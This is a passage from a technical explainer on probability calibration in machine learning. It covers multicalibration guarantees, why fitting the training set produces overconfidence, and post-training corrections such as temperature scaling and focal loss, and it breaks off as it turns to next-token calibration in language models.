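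Even at model sizes the theorem doesn't exempt, the guarantee is weak for small groups of people. If a group makes up a fraction q of the population, a model that passes the group's test within γ can still have an average error of up to γ/q in that group. When γ = 0.1, this puts no limit on the error for a group that makes up 5% of the population. Lowering the limit to 0.1 for that group requires γ = 0.005, which means α = 0.000025, and the theorem could then exempt about two million sizes.

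The result for log loss is similar, but the test adjusts the logit instead of the probability. At most 0.693·(k + 1)/α sizes are unlucky, and the tolerance becomes √(α/2). With the same k and α, at most 3,535 sizes are unlucky and the tolerance is about 0.07.

### A case where many sizes are unlucky

The counting argument uses very little about neural networks and works for any sequence of growing families of predictors in which a corrected predictor fits into a slightly larger family. Błasiok and colleagues use functions called juntas to show that an argument this general cannot give a much better result.

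An n-junta is a function that depends on only n of the inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Here the tests depend only on the inputs, not on the prediction. The counting argument shows that if each test can use k inputs, the best n-junta passes every test to within √α for all but at most k/α values of n.

For the lower bound, Błasiok and colleagues let the label be the majority vote of m independent, evenly random inputs. A predictor that uses at most m − k inputs must ignore at least k of them. Take the majority vote of k ignored inputs as the test, with k and m odd. The predictions are independent of this vote, but the label is not, and the average of the vote times the error is more than

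(1/π) · √(k/m).

If m is at most k/(π²α), this exceeds √α, so every junta with at most m − k inputs fails. In general, for α up to about 0.025, at least k/(6π²α) sizes are unlucky. This lower bound is within a constant factor of about 59 of the upper bound.

With k = 50 and α = 0.01, the construction uses a vote of 495 inputs and tests with 49 of them. The unlucky sizes are then exactly those from 0 to 446, compared with an upper bound of 5,000.

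In this example, though, the best n-junta is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, even at the unlucky sizes. Changing a junta's outputs never requires another input, so juntas of any size are closed under post-processing, just like decision trees. The best n-junta fails multicalibration only because the tests use information it lacks. The lower bound therefore limits what the counting argument can prove about multicalibration, and neural networks may have far fewer unlucky sizes than the theorem allows.

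### What gradient descent adds

All these results are about networks whose loss is at or near the lowest for their family, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that loss. Błasiok and colleagues give two reasons why gradient descent might still find corrections.

According to a popular hypothesis, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing the loss plus a hidden complexity penalty. If this is true, and a correction adds only a little to the penalty, the result for explicit penalties applies. No one has identified the penalty, so it is hard to check whether a correction adds only a little to it.

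The other is that a deep network may be easy to change from f to a corrected f. If the correction would lower the loss, gradient descent would probably have found it before training ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture informal and speculative. It could fail if the corrected network is far away in parameter space, or if the loss is higher on the way there.

There are proofs for some algorithms, but they rely on strong assumptions. Futami and Nitanda study networks with one hidden layer, in which gradient descent adjusts the hidden units while the output weights stay fixed. They show that smCE on the training cases becomes small with enough hidden units and training steps, assuming that the two labels can be separated with a clear margin after a transformation determined by the network. Training can then push nearly every prediction towards the correct label, and predictions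 that almost equal the labels are almost calibrated. The proof therefore doesn't cover a problem like the two overlapping intervals, where half the labels are coin flips.

For gradient-boosted trees, Futami and Nitanda need no margin, but they require the maximum tree depth to be at least the number of input features. They note that much shallower trees are often well calibrated in practice, so this condition is probably stronger than necessary.

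Experiments on multicalibration are also limited. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites work by Hansen and colleagues, who found that on some benchmark tasks, training models with methods that aim only at ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than setting some data aside for a separate multicalibration step. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the tasks and the tests, and it does not show that networks trained only to minimize a loss are multicalibrated.

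Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding from their multicalibration paper that minimizing loss is enough to make a model fair. No test can protect a group that cannot be identified from the inputs, they point out, and their theorem does not show how to choose k. They recommend that developers who know which groups matter check those groups directly, and collect more data or add input features if necessary.

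### Why the small networks of 2005 were calibrated

The networks that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested in 2005 were well calibrated. The theorem doesn't guarantee calibration for networks that small, so it doesn't explain this result.

Part of the explanation may be that even a small network can scale its logits and add a constant to them through its last layer. At the lowest loss, making all its predictions more or less extreme therefore cannot improve it. The only calibration errors that can remain are those that require a nonlinear change to the logits, and a few hidden units can already make some of these changes. If the true log-odds in the 2005 problems were fairly smooth functions of the inputs, this may have been enough for good calibration.

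Selection probably helped too, since the diagrams showed only the best-calibrated network for each problem. In an early summary, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana report about 2,000 models per problem, across seven learning methods and many parameter settings. Separating these explanations would require training small networks of every size on nearly unlimited data and measuring the remaining gap, which no one has done.

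In 2017, temperature scaling removed most of the 110-layer ResNet's miscalibration. Shrinking the weights and constants in the network's last layer would have had the same effect, so limited capacity cannot explain most of its overconfidence. Training had left its expected loss well above the lowest that its architecture allowed.

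## Why fitting the training set leaves a model overconfident on new data

A network's training loss can be near its minimum even when a simple correction to the network's outputs would considerably lower its loss on new examples.

### How larger logits lower one loss and raise the other

Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right but only 90% of test examples. For simplicity, suppose also that its logit is always t when it predicts label 1 and −t when it predicts label 0. Its confidence in every prediction is then 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

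The log loss of a right answer is ln(1 + e^(−t)), which is therefore the whole training loss, and it falls forever as t grows. A wrong answer costs t more than a right one. Since a tenth of the test answers are wrong, the test loss is

ln(1 + e^(−t)) + 0.1·t.

This is lowest when the confidence is 0.9, at t = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

| Logit size t | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Training ECE | Test ECE |
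|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.007 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | 0.100 |

The network gives the same answers in every row. At t = 5, shrinking the logits to 2.2 would lower the test loss by 0.18. The training loss is only 0.007, and no correction could lower it by more than that, because log loss is never negative. Likewise, any network's post-processing gap on its training set is at most its training loss, so by the main theorem its smCE there is at most √(training loss / 2). A network that fits its training set closely is therefore always calibrated on that set, whether or not it is calibrated on new data.

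No value of t calibrates the model on both sets. The confidence is the same on both, but the accuracy differs by 0.1, so the two calibration errors always add up to at least 0.1.

Once a real network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer enlarges the logits and lowers the training log loss further, so no finite weights minimize that loss. But the logits grow more and more slowly during training. Gradient descent on t alone, starting from 0 with a step size of 1, brings t to 2.2 after about 10 steps, 5 after about 150 and 10 after about 22,000.

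The overconfidence would be harder to detect with squared loss. As t increases from 2.2 to very large values, the squared loss on the test cases rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, although the test ECE rises from 0 to 0.1, as before.

### The gap between training and test calibration

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* separates the two sources of miscalibration with a simple inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

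This holds for any two numbers, so what matters is how large each term is in practice. The researchers found that networks trained with log loss usually had a training ECE near zero, even early in training, when they still misclassified many training images. They also found that the gap between test and training ECE stayed below the gap between test and training error rates. If both findings hold, a network whose error rate is about the same on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated.

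In most of the experiments, the researchers trained networks to tell cars from trucks using CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. They trained a small Vision Transformer for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. For about the first thousand batches, its training and test ECE were both below 0.05, although it initially misclassified more than 20% of the test images. It then began to give most images a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error rate, as in the bottom row of the table above.

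The same kind of network, trained on fresh images in every pass, had a test ECE at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test error rates. Among networks that reused fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, test ECE rose almost in proportion to test error. So overconfidence depended on the number of parameters relative to the number of different examples, not on the number of parameters alone.

The bound on the difference in ECE held for ResNets, Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixers and three other designs, and in tests with ten classes. But it was observed only on small images, using binned ECE and no data augmentation or pretraining, and the researchers do not claim it is universal. It also cannot explain the underconfident ImageNet classifiers described earlier, because fitting the training set too closely makes a network overconfident.

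*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result under stronger assumptions. If the distribution of a classifier's behaviour is similar enough on training and test data, its expected binned calibration error is also similar on both.

A single pass of training over a huge dataset nearly removes the gap. Each example is new when the network computes its loss, so the average loss on each fresh batch is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. In the example above, if the confidence exceeded 0.9, mistakes on fresh examples would push t back down. A network trained this way should be about as well calibrated on new data from the same source as on its training data, however many parameters it has. It can still be miscalibrated on both if it has too little capacity or if training stops far from the minimum.

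### Overconfidence when the model is correct

Models too small to memorize their training sets can also be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that overconfidence arises in logistic regression with many more examples than parameters, even when the data follow exactly the form that the model assumes.

In their setting, each input has d features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the true logit is a weighted sum of them. Logistic regression estimates the d weights from n examples, with no penalty on their size. Bai and colleagues let d and n grow together with a small fixed ratio d/n. For every prediction p above 0.5, the event then happens less often than predicted, by approximately

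C_p · d/n,

where C_p is a positive number that depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector. Predictions below 0.5 are too low in the same way. With ten times as many examples per parameter, the excess confidence falls to roughly a tenth, but its direction stays the same.

The reason is geometric. Let w\* be the vector of true weights, ŵ the vector of estimated weights and θ the angle between them. Among cases with estimated logit z, the true logit is normally distributed with

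mean z · cos θ · ‖w\*‖ / ‖ŵ‖ and standard deviation ‖w\*‖ · sin θ.

Estimation errors tilt ŵ away from w\* and tend to make it longer, because they add a component in every direction. The average true logit is therefore closer to zero than the predicted logit z. The spread of true logits lowers the frequency further. Because the sigmoid flattens above zero, a true logit below the average lowers the probability by more than one equally far above the average raises it.

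Suppose w\* has length 1, ŵ has length 1.3, and the angle between them is 30 degrees. When the model predicts 0.9, a logit of 2.2, the true logits average 1.46 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the event happens about 80% of the time. Yet rescaling the logits cannot lower the training loss at its minimum. The extra length of ŵ fits chance patterns in the training labels that new cases do not share.

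This effect doesn't appear in classical statistics, which keeps d fixed while n grows. The calibration error is then about as likely to be positive as negative, and shrinks like 1/√n. Bai and colleagues argue that letting d grow with n is more realistic. In simulations with d = 100 and between 4 and 100 examples per parameter, logistic regression was always overconfident, and the measured curves almost coincided with the theoretical ones.

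They also tried five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features per image. To create a problem where the model is correct, they fitted logistic regression to the real labels, drew artificial labels from its predictions, and fitted it again to those. It was overconfident with both kinds of labels, and more so with the artificial ones. A correct model can therefore be overconfident on realistic inputs too.

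Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. Bai and colleagues produced slight underconfidence by replacing the sigmoid with a specially designed curve that steepens just above zero, but in the simulation this occurred only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. With the ordinary sigmoid, a penalty on large weights generally reduces overconfidence if it shortens ŵ without turning it much further from the direction of w\*. The penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy.

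### Early stopping with more parameters than examples

Logistic regression with at least as many independent features as training examples can usually separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are partly random. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, again with normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a true logistic model.

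Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one that separates the two labels by the widest margin. The expected log loss on new cases goes to infinity, because randomness in the labels makes some mistakes inevitable and the loss on them keeps growing. All predictions approach 0 or 1, so the ECE approaches the error rate.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues proved that when the same algorithm is stopped at the right time, its expected log loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, for every problem of this form. They define calibration error as the average squared distance between the prediction and the true probability f\*. This is a stricter standard than calibration, so their result implies that the ECE also goes to zero.

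The proof shows how stopping limits the weights. Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and let w_t be the weights after t steps of size η, starting from zero. For small enough steps and any fixed weights u,

‖w_t − u‖² / (2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηt).

As long as the training loss L(w_t) is at least L(u), the distance ‖w_t − u‖ is at most ‖u‖, so w_t is at most twice as long as u. Wu and colleagues take u to be the true weights, or a version that keeps only their most important components, and stop training as soon as the loss falls to L(u). Training further would make the model fit the training labels better than u does.

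This guarantee assumes a perfectly chosen stopping time, which requires knowing the true weights. Developers don't know them, so they have to choose the stopping point from held-out data. They can also recalibrate the model afterwards.

Shrinking the logits after training cannot always make up for training too long, because training too long can also worsen the direction of the weights. Wu and colleagues describe a class of problems in which every model that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the lowest possible by at least the order of 1/√(ln n). Halving that lower bound requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴, for example from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

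Stopping training early also resembles penalizing large weights. With a matching penalty strength, the early-stopped and penalized weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The match is loose, but it is consistent with a 2017 finding that more weight decay made a deep ResNet better calibrated.

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer. Even with the best penalty, the calibration error followed a curve like double descent, rising and then falling again as the number of parameters grew. Averaging predictions over many plausible last-layer weights gave good calibration but led to more mistakes.

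### Guarantees from a finite training set

The smCE on new data is at most the smCE on the training set plus the difference between the two. Futami and Nitanda bound this difference, for all predictors in a family at once, by

C · R · (log 2n)² + terms of order 1/√n.

Here C is a constant and R is the family's Rademacher complexity. To compute R, we give each example a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the predictor whose outputs correlate best with the signs. R is the average of this best correlation, so it measures how well the family can fit noise.

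More training lowers the first part of the bound, the training smCE, but raises the second, the complexity term. In kernel boosting, which adds a smoothed version of the current errors to the logits at each step, the bound on the training smCE shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, while the complexity term grows like √(T/n) for n training examples. Choosing T to balance the two makes their sum shrink like n^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed smCE requires 16 times as many examples. The proof also assumes that some function separates the training labels with a clear margin.

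For boosted trees the bound shrinks faster, like 1/√n, but its complexity term contains √(2^m / n), where m is the tree depth and must be at least the number of features. With 20 features, 2^m is more than a million, so the bound is useless unless n is much larger than 2^m.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, start instead from a standard penalty. Training minimizes the average squared loss plus λ·‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ is at most 1 for every predictor in the family. If the family is closed under post-processing, a correction can raise the penalty by at most λ. The post-processing gap on the training set is therefore at most λ plus the optimization error, which is how far training stopped above the lowest penalized loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

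smCE ≤ √(λ + optimization error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Fujisawa and Futami checked the closure assumption for kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The assumption holds for the Laplace kernel with one numeric input, but fails for the Laplace kernel with several inputs and for the Gaussian kernel with any number of inputs. For these and similarly flexible kernels, they prove another bound without assuming closure, and give its rate as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

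The guarantees are modest even in the favourable case. For the predictor selected by training with the Laplace kernel, the complexity term is 30/√(nλ). With a million examples and no optimization error, the bound is smallest at λ = 0.03, where it is about 0.35, compared with about 0.38 for the bound without closure. Always predicting 1/2 guarantees an smCE of at most 0.5 without any data.

In experiments on artificial data with one input, the smCE was lowest at an intermediate λ, as the bound suggests. With an extremely large λ, kernel logistic regression predicted almost exactly the base rate for every example, and its smCE fell towards zero again. The one-input case matters because it includes recalibration, where the only input is another model's prediction.

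These bounds are far from explaining calibration in large networks. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training examples can output 1 wherever the random sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, which makes R equal to 1/2. The term 6R is then 3, so the bound is uninformative because smCE never exceeds 1. In addition, the set of networks of a fixed size is not closed under post-processing, and we cannot compute their optimization error because we do not know their lowest possible training loss. Any useful bound would have to depend on which network training finds among the many that fit the data.

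### Calibration and curvature during training

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) looked for such a dependence in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked its calibration error (ECE) and the sharpness of its loss throughout training. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change, measured in the direction where it curves most.

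On the training set, ECE and sharpness both started low, rose together, and fell again later. This qualifies the earlier finding that training ECE stays near zero throughout. How closely the two moved together depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights:

| Optimizer | Correlation of sharpness with training ECE | Correlation of sharpness with test ECE |
|---|---|---|
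| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD (gradients from random batches) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM (favours flat regions of the loss) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW (adapts the step for each weight) | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon (evens out step sizes across directions) | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Such correlations are weak evidence that sharpness affects calibration, since any two quantities that rise and fall at similar times are correlated, even if neither affects the other. The correlation for Muon on the test set also varied so much between learning rates that it is indistinguishable from zero.

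With Muon, the training ECE dropped almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Once every training image has a positive margin, the training ECE equals the average of one minus the confidence. It then lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times the average of e^(−margin), where K is the number of classes. Muon produced unusually large margins on the training images, which brought the training ECE close to zero. But the network was also highly confident on test images it got wrong, which kept the test ECE high.

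They prove a similar upper bound for new data, using the smallest margin within a short distance of each input. But a misclassified image has a negative margin and contributes more than 1 to the average in the bound. With ten classes, the bound on the ECE therefore exceeds 1 when more than about 11% of the test images are misclassified, as happened in all their tests of a larger network.

Those tests used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Morosini and colleagues compared ordinary log loss with CalMO, a version that adds two penalties. One penalizes predictions that change when an adversary slightly alters the image, and the other penalizes margins that change quickly with the input.

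| Optimizer | Accuracy, log loss | Test ECE, log loss | Accuracy, CalMO | Test ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 | 80.1% | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 | 83.2% | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 | 81.7% | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 | 85.2% | 0.017 |

With ordinary log loss, Muon's test ECE was between those of AdamW and SGD. It may not have stood out because the figures come from the step with the best validation result, before the longest-trained networks had become most overconfident. CalMO lowered the test ECE with every optimizer, most of all with Muon. But SAM with ordinary log loss had an ECE of 0.020, about as low as Muon's with both penalties, and was more accurate.

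## Correcting probabilities after training, and changing the loss to restrain confidence

An overconfident network may still choose its answers well, so developers often leave the network unchanged and correct only its probabilities. Others change the training loss to keep the probabilities from becoming so extreme.

### Searching for a correction on held-out data

To find a correction, developers run the trained network on examples that it has not trained on. They then search a family of post-processing functions for the one that gives the lowest average proper loss. The examples must be new because a network that has memorized its training set has almost no training loss left to remove. The usual methods search different families:

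- **Platt scaling**, for two labels, replaces the logit z with a·z + b and chooses a and b to minimize log loss. This is logistic regression with the network's logit as its only input.
- **Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one positive number T, also chosen to minimize log loss. It works for any number of classes.
- **Vector scaling** gives each class its own multiplier and shift, and **matrix scaling** also lets each logit affect the others. With K classes, matrix scaling has K² + K numbers to fit.
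- **Isotonic regression**, for two labels, chooses among all functions that never decrease, and minimizes squared loss.

To fit an isotonic function, we sort the held-out cases by prediction and give each case its own label as a starting value. Wherever the values decrease, we replace the neighbouring values with their average, and we repeat this until the values no longer decrease anywhere. Labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With few held-out cases, the function can output exactly 0 or 1, and the log loss is infinite if even one later case given such an output has the opposite label.

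The drop in loss after fitting a correction also gives a rough estimate of the calibration term of a proper loss, without binning the predictions. This works because the best unrestricted correction removes exactly that term, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves for any number of classes.

### Temperature scaling on one set of logits

Suppose a network gives every held-out image the logits 4, 2 and 0, in an order that depends on the image. The highest-scoring class is correct for 70% of the images, the second for 20% and the third for 10%.

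| Temperature T | Probabilities | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.943 |
| 1.89 | 0.681, 0.237, 0.082 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.563, 0.289, 0.148 | 0.842 |

The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. At the minimum, the average logit under the network's probabilities equals the average logit of the correct class. The correct class has an average logit of 0.7 · 4 + 0.2 · 2 = 3.2. The average under the network's probabilities is 3.7 at T = 1 and 3.2 at T ≈ 1.89.

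The corrected probabilities are still not 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which would give a loss of 0.802, because T is a single number and can match only one average. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) matches a different average by choosing T so that average confidence equals accuracy, which gives T ≈ 1.77 in the example. The two rules gave similar results on eight image classifiers. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, minimizing log loss gave T = 1.78 and lowered the ECE from 0.079 to 0.030, while matching the accuracy gave T = 1.86 and an ECE of 0.025.

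Guo and colleagues compared the corrections on the overconfident networks of 2017:

| Data and network | ECE before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.022 | did not converge | 0.052 |
| News articles | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
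| Movie reviews, 5 classes | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling did best overall on the image datasets, though it was the least flexible method. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters to only 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted. Vector scaling chose nearly the same multiplier for every class, which suggests that these networks were similarly overconfident across classes. Temperature scaling also never changes which class the network predicts, whereas isotonic regression can when there are more than two classes, because it corrects each class separately and then rescales the results.

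### What one temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling lowers every confidence when the temperature is above 1 and raises them all when it is below 1. Suppose a network is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and 85% when its confidence is 0.95. Any temperature that improves one of these confidences makes the other worse. Isotonic regression can correct both, given enough data.

Temperature scaling also fails if a network is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, but vector scaling may help because it adjusts each class's score separately. Correcting the outputs cannot fix errors that cancel between groups of people, as in the earlier disease-risk example.

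Temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error in some idealized cases. Berta and colleagues consider two equally common labels, where the logits for each label follow a normal distribution and the two distributions have the same spread and opposite means. The true log-odds are then proportional to the logit, so dividing it by the right temperature gives the true probabilities. If the labels are not equally common, the correction also needs the constant shift that Platt scaling adds.

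Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, correct the overconfidence that logistic regression shows when it has few examples per feature. For normally distributed inputs, their method, angular calibration, uses the angle θ between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights, and replaces the prediction σ(z) with

E[σ(cos θ · z/‖ŵ‖ + sin θ · Z)],

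where σ is the sigmoid, Z is standard normal noise, and the true weights have length 1. The more ŵ points in the wrong direction, the more noise the formula mixes in. If θ is 90 degrees, the logit is useless and everyone gets the base rate.

In the earlier example, where ŵ had length 1.3 and θ was 30 degrees, angular calibration changes a prediction of 0.9 to the true frequency, about 0.80. Dividing the logit by 1.57 has almost the same effect.

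Li and Sur prove that angular calibration's predictions become calibrated as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Their expected loss also approaches the lowest that any function of the logit can achieve, which rules out useless solutions such as always predicting the base rate. If the true curve is the normal cumulative distribution, which the sigmoid closely resembles, the angular formula has exactly the form of Platt scaling. In that case, Platt scaling converges to angular calibration as the held-out set grows.

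Platt scaling can fail when the held-out set is too small. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features, it failed with 100 held-out cases and worked with 20,000. Li and Sur also tested features taken from an image network, with artificial labels. The ECE was 0.124 before correction, 0.056 after Platt scaling on 100 cases, 0.026 after Platt scaling on 500, and 0.020 after angular calibration. However, they used the true angle for angular calibration because their estimate of it was unstable on real features.

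### Refine first, then calibrate

If a cheap correction can remove most of the calibration term, it makes little sense to let that term decide when training stops. Berta and colleagues found that the calibration term and the rest of the loss, the refinement term, usually reach their lowest values at different times. These invented figures show the consequence:

| Passes through the data | Calibration term | Refinement term | Validation loss |
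|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Ordinary early stopping picks the network after 100 passes, and a perfect correction then lowers its loss to 0.26. The network after 200 passes has a higher loss before correction, but a perfect correction would lower it to 0.22. Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature after every pass and keep the network with the lowest validation loss after that correction.

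This gave a lower test log loss than ordinary stopping followed by temperature scaling for two kinds of ResNet on three image datasets. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller datasets were noisy. In the paper's analysis of penalized logistic regression, the gain was about 2% in one typical case and up to 25% in others. When only a few features are informative, the refinement term can reach its minimum before the calibration term rather than after it.

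### What the changed losses minimize

Label smoothing keeps log loss but changes the labels. The correct class gets 1 − ε instead of 1, and the other classes share ε. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves. If p is the probability given to the correct class, it is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p,

where γ is a positive number chosen in advance. Calibration penalties leave the log loss alone and add a multiple of a differentiable calibration error, such as the kernel measure MMCE.

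| Training loss | Best report if the true probability is 0.9 (two labels) |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.69 |
| Log loss plus MMCE | 0.90 |

Label smoothing and focal loss are not proper, so with unlimited data they would make a flexible network underconfident. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With more than two classes, focal loss can also make a probability too high.

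This bias can help a network that has memorized its training set. The earlier network gets every training example right but only 90% of new ones. With ε = 0.1, the label-smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which happens to match the network's accuracy on new examples. If the network were right on 97% of new examples, the same ε would make it underconfident.

AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (2024) explains focal loss in a similar way, as a proper loss applied to a more confident version of the network's prediction. With two labels and γ = 2, an output of 0.69 becomes 0.9 in this version, and the logit is always multiplied by roughly 2.45 to 3. After overfitting, the more confident version is overconfident on new data, as with any proper loss, but the network's actual output is less confident and may be about right. In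 effect, focal loss includes temperature scaling, but γ sets the temperature before anyone has measured the overconfidence.

Focal loss also slows the growth of the logits. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that its gradient is the log-loss gradient times

(1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p.

For γ = 2, this factor is almost 1 at p = 0.3 but only 0.03 at p = 0.9, so an example has little effect on training once the model gives its label a high probability. In their ResNet-50 experiments on CIFAR-10, the last-layer weights eventually grew larger when training with log loss than with focal loss, and the log loss on misclassified test images rose much more. But focal loss on a training label is still lowest at p = 1, so it slows the growth of the logits without limiting their size.

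A calibration penalty does not have this bias if the network can represent the true probabilities, because they minimize both the log loss and the penalty. But the penalty measures calibration on the training set, so it nearly vanishes once the network has memorized the labels, which is when overconfidence on new data is worst.

### Whether the gains survive temperature scaling

A changed loss requires retraining, and according to *h-calibration* (2025) it often lowers accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary network after temperature scaling. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, made this comparison, choosing the settings of every method by validation log loss. The table gives test log loss before and after temperature scaling:

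| Data and network | Log loss | Focal loss | Label smoothing | MMCE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.203 → 0.203 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.894 → 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.884 → 0.831 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.496 → 1.495 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 1.480 → 1.461 |
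| News articles | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.765 → 0.697 |

On images, most of the gains disappeared after temperature scaling. Label smoothing and MMCE were then worse than ordinary log loss in every test, and focal loss kept a clear advantage only for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR tests, the difference in ECE between methods shrank from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1. Berta and colleagues cite a similar 2021 finding that changing the loss improves calibration before a correction but not after it. On the news articles, however, all three changed losses still did better than log loss after temperature scaling.

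Horowitz and Gal's own method penalizes the network for giving different probabilities to examples with similar internal representations. Averaging over neighbours can remove errors that differ between them, but not overconfidence that they share. Temperature scaling can remove that shared overconfidence, so the two methods work well together. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest log loss in seven of eight tests on image and tabular data, including 0.794 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

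### Learning accuracy and calibration together

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, treat the last layer as the correction and train it alongside the rest of the network, at a lower learning rate. Both parts minimize log loss on the same training data, so the method needs no held-out set to fit the correction.

For a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5% and lowered the log loss from 2.98 to 1.08, compared with 1.78 for temperature scaling. But the original network was weak compared with Horowitz and Gal's ordinary ResNet-50, which had a log loss of 0.878 on the same dataset, so part of the gain may come from repairing a poor training recipe. On CIFAR-10, the new method and temperature scaling both reached a log loss of 0.38, while matrix scaling reached 0.28. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the new method did worse than temperature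 scaling, with a log loss of 1.57 against 1.19.

A temperature fitted to a language model on one kind of question often fails on another. To address this, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible token, a word or piece of a word, its own temperature and shift within the training loss. The method adjusts these numbers to make the model's predictions on held-out questions more spread out, while the model keeps minimizing the training loss. The paper reports better calibration, especially on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But spreading out the predictions is not a proper objective, since it rewards lower confidence even when the confidence is already correct, so the method depends on the training loss to stop the model from becoming underconfident.

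## Why pretrained language models are often calibrated on the next token

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It minimizes log loss, as the overconfident image classifiers of 2017 did, but its probabilities are often close to calibrated when training ends, without temperature scaling or a change to the loss.

### Log loss over a vocabulary

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model is therefore a classifier with one class per vocabulary token, and the correct class is the token that comes next in the text.

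The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The log losses on the tokens therefore add up to the log loss on the whole text:

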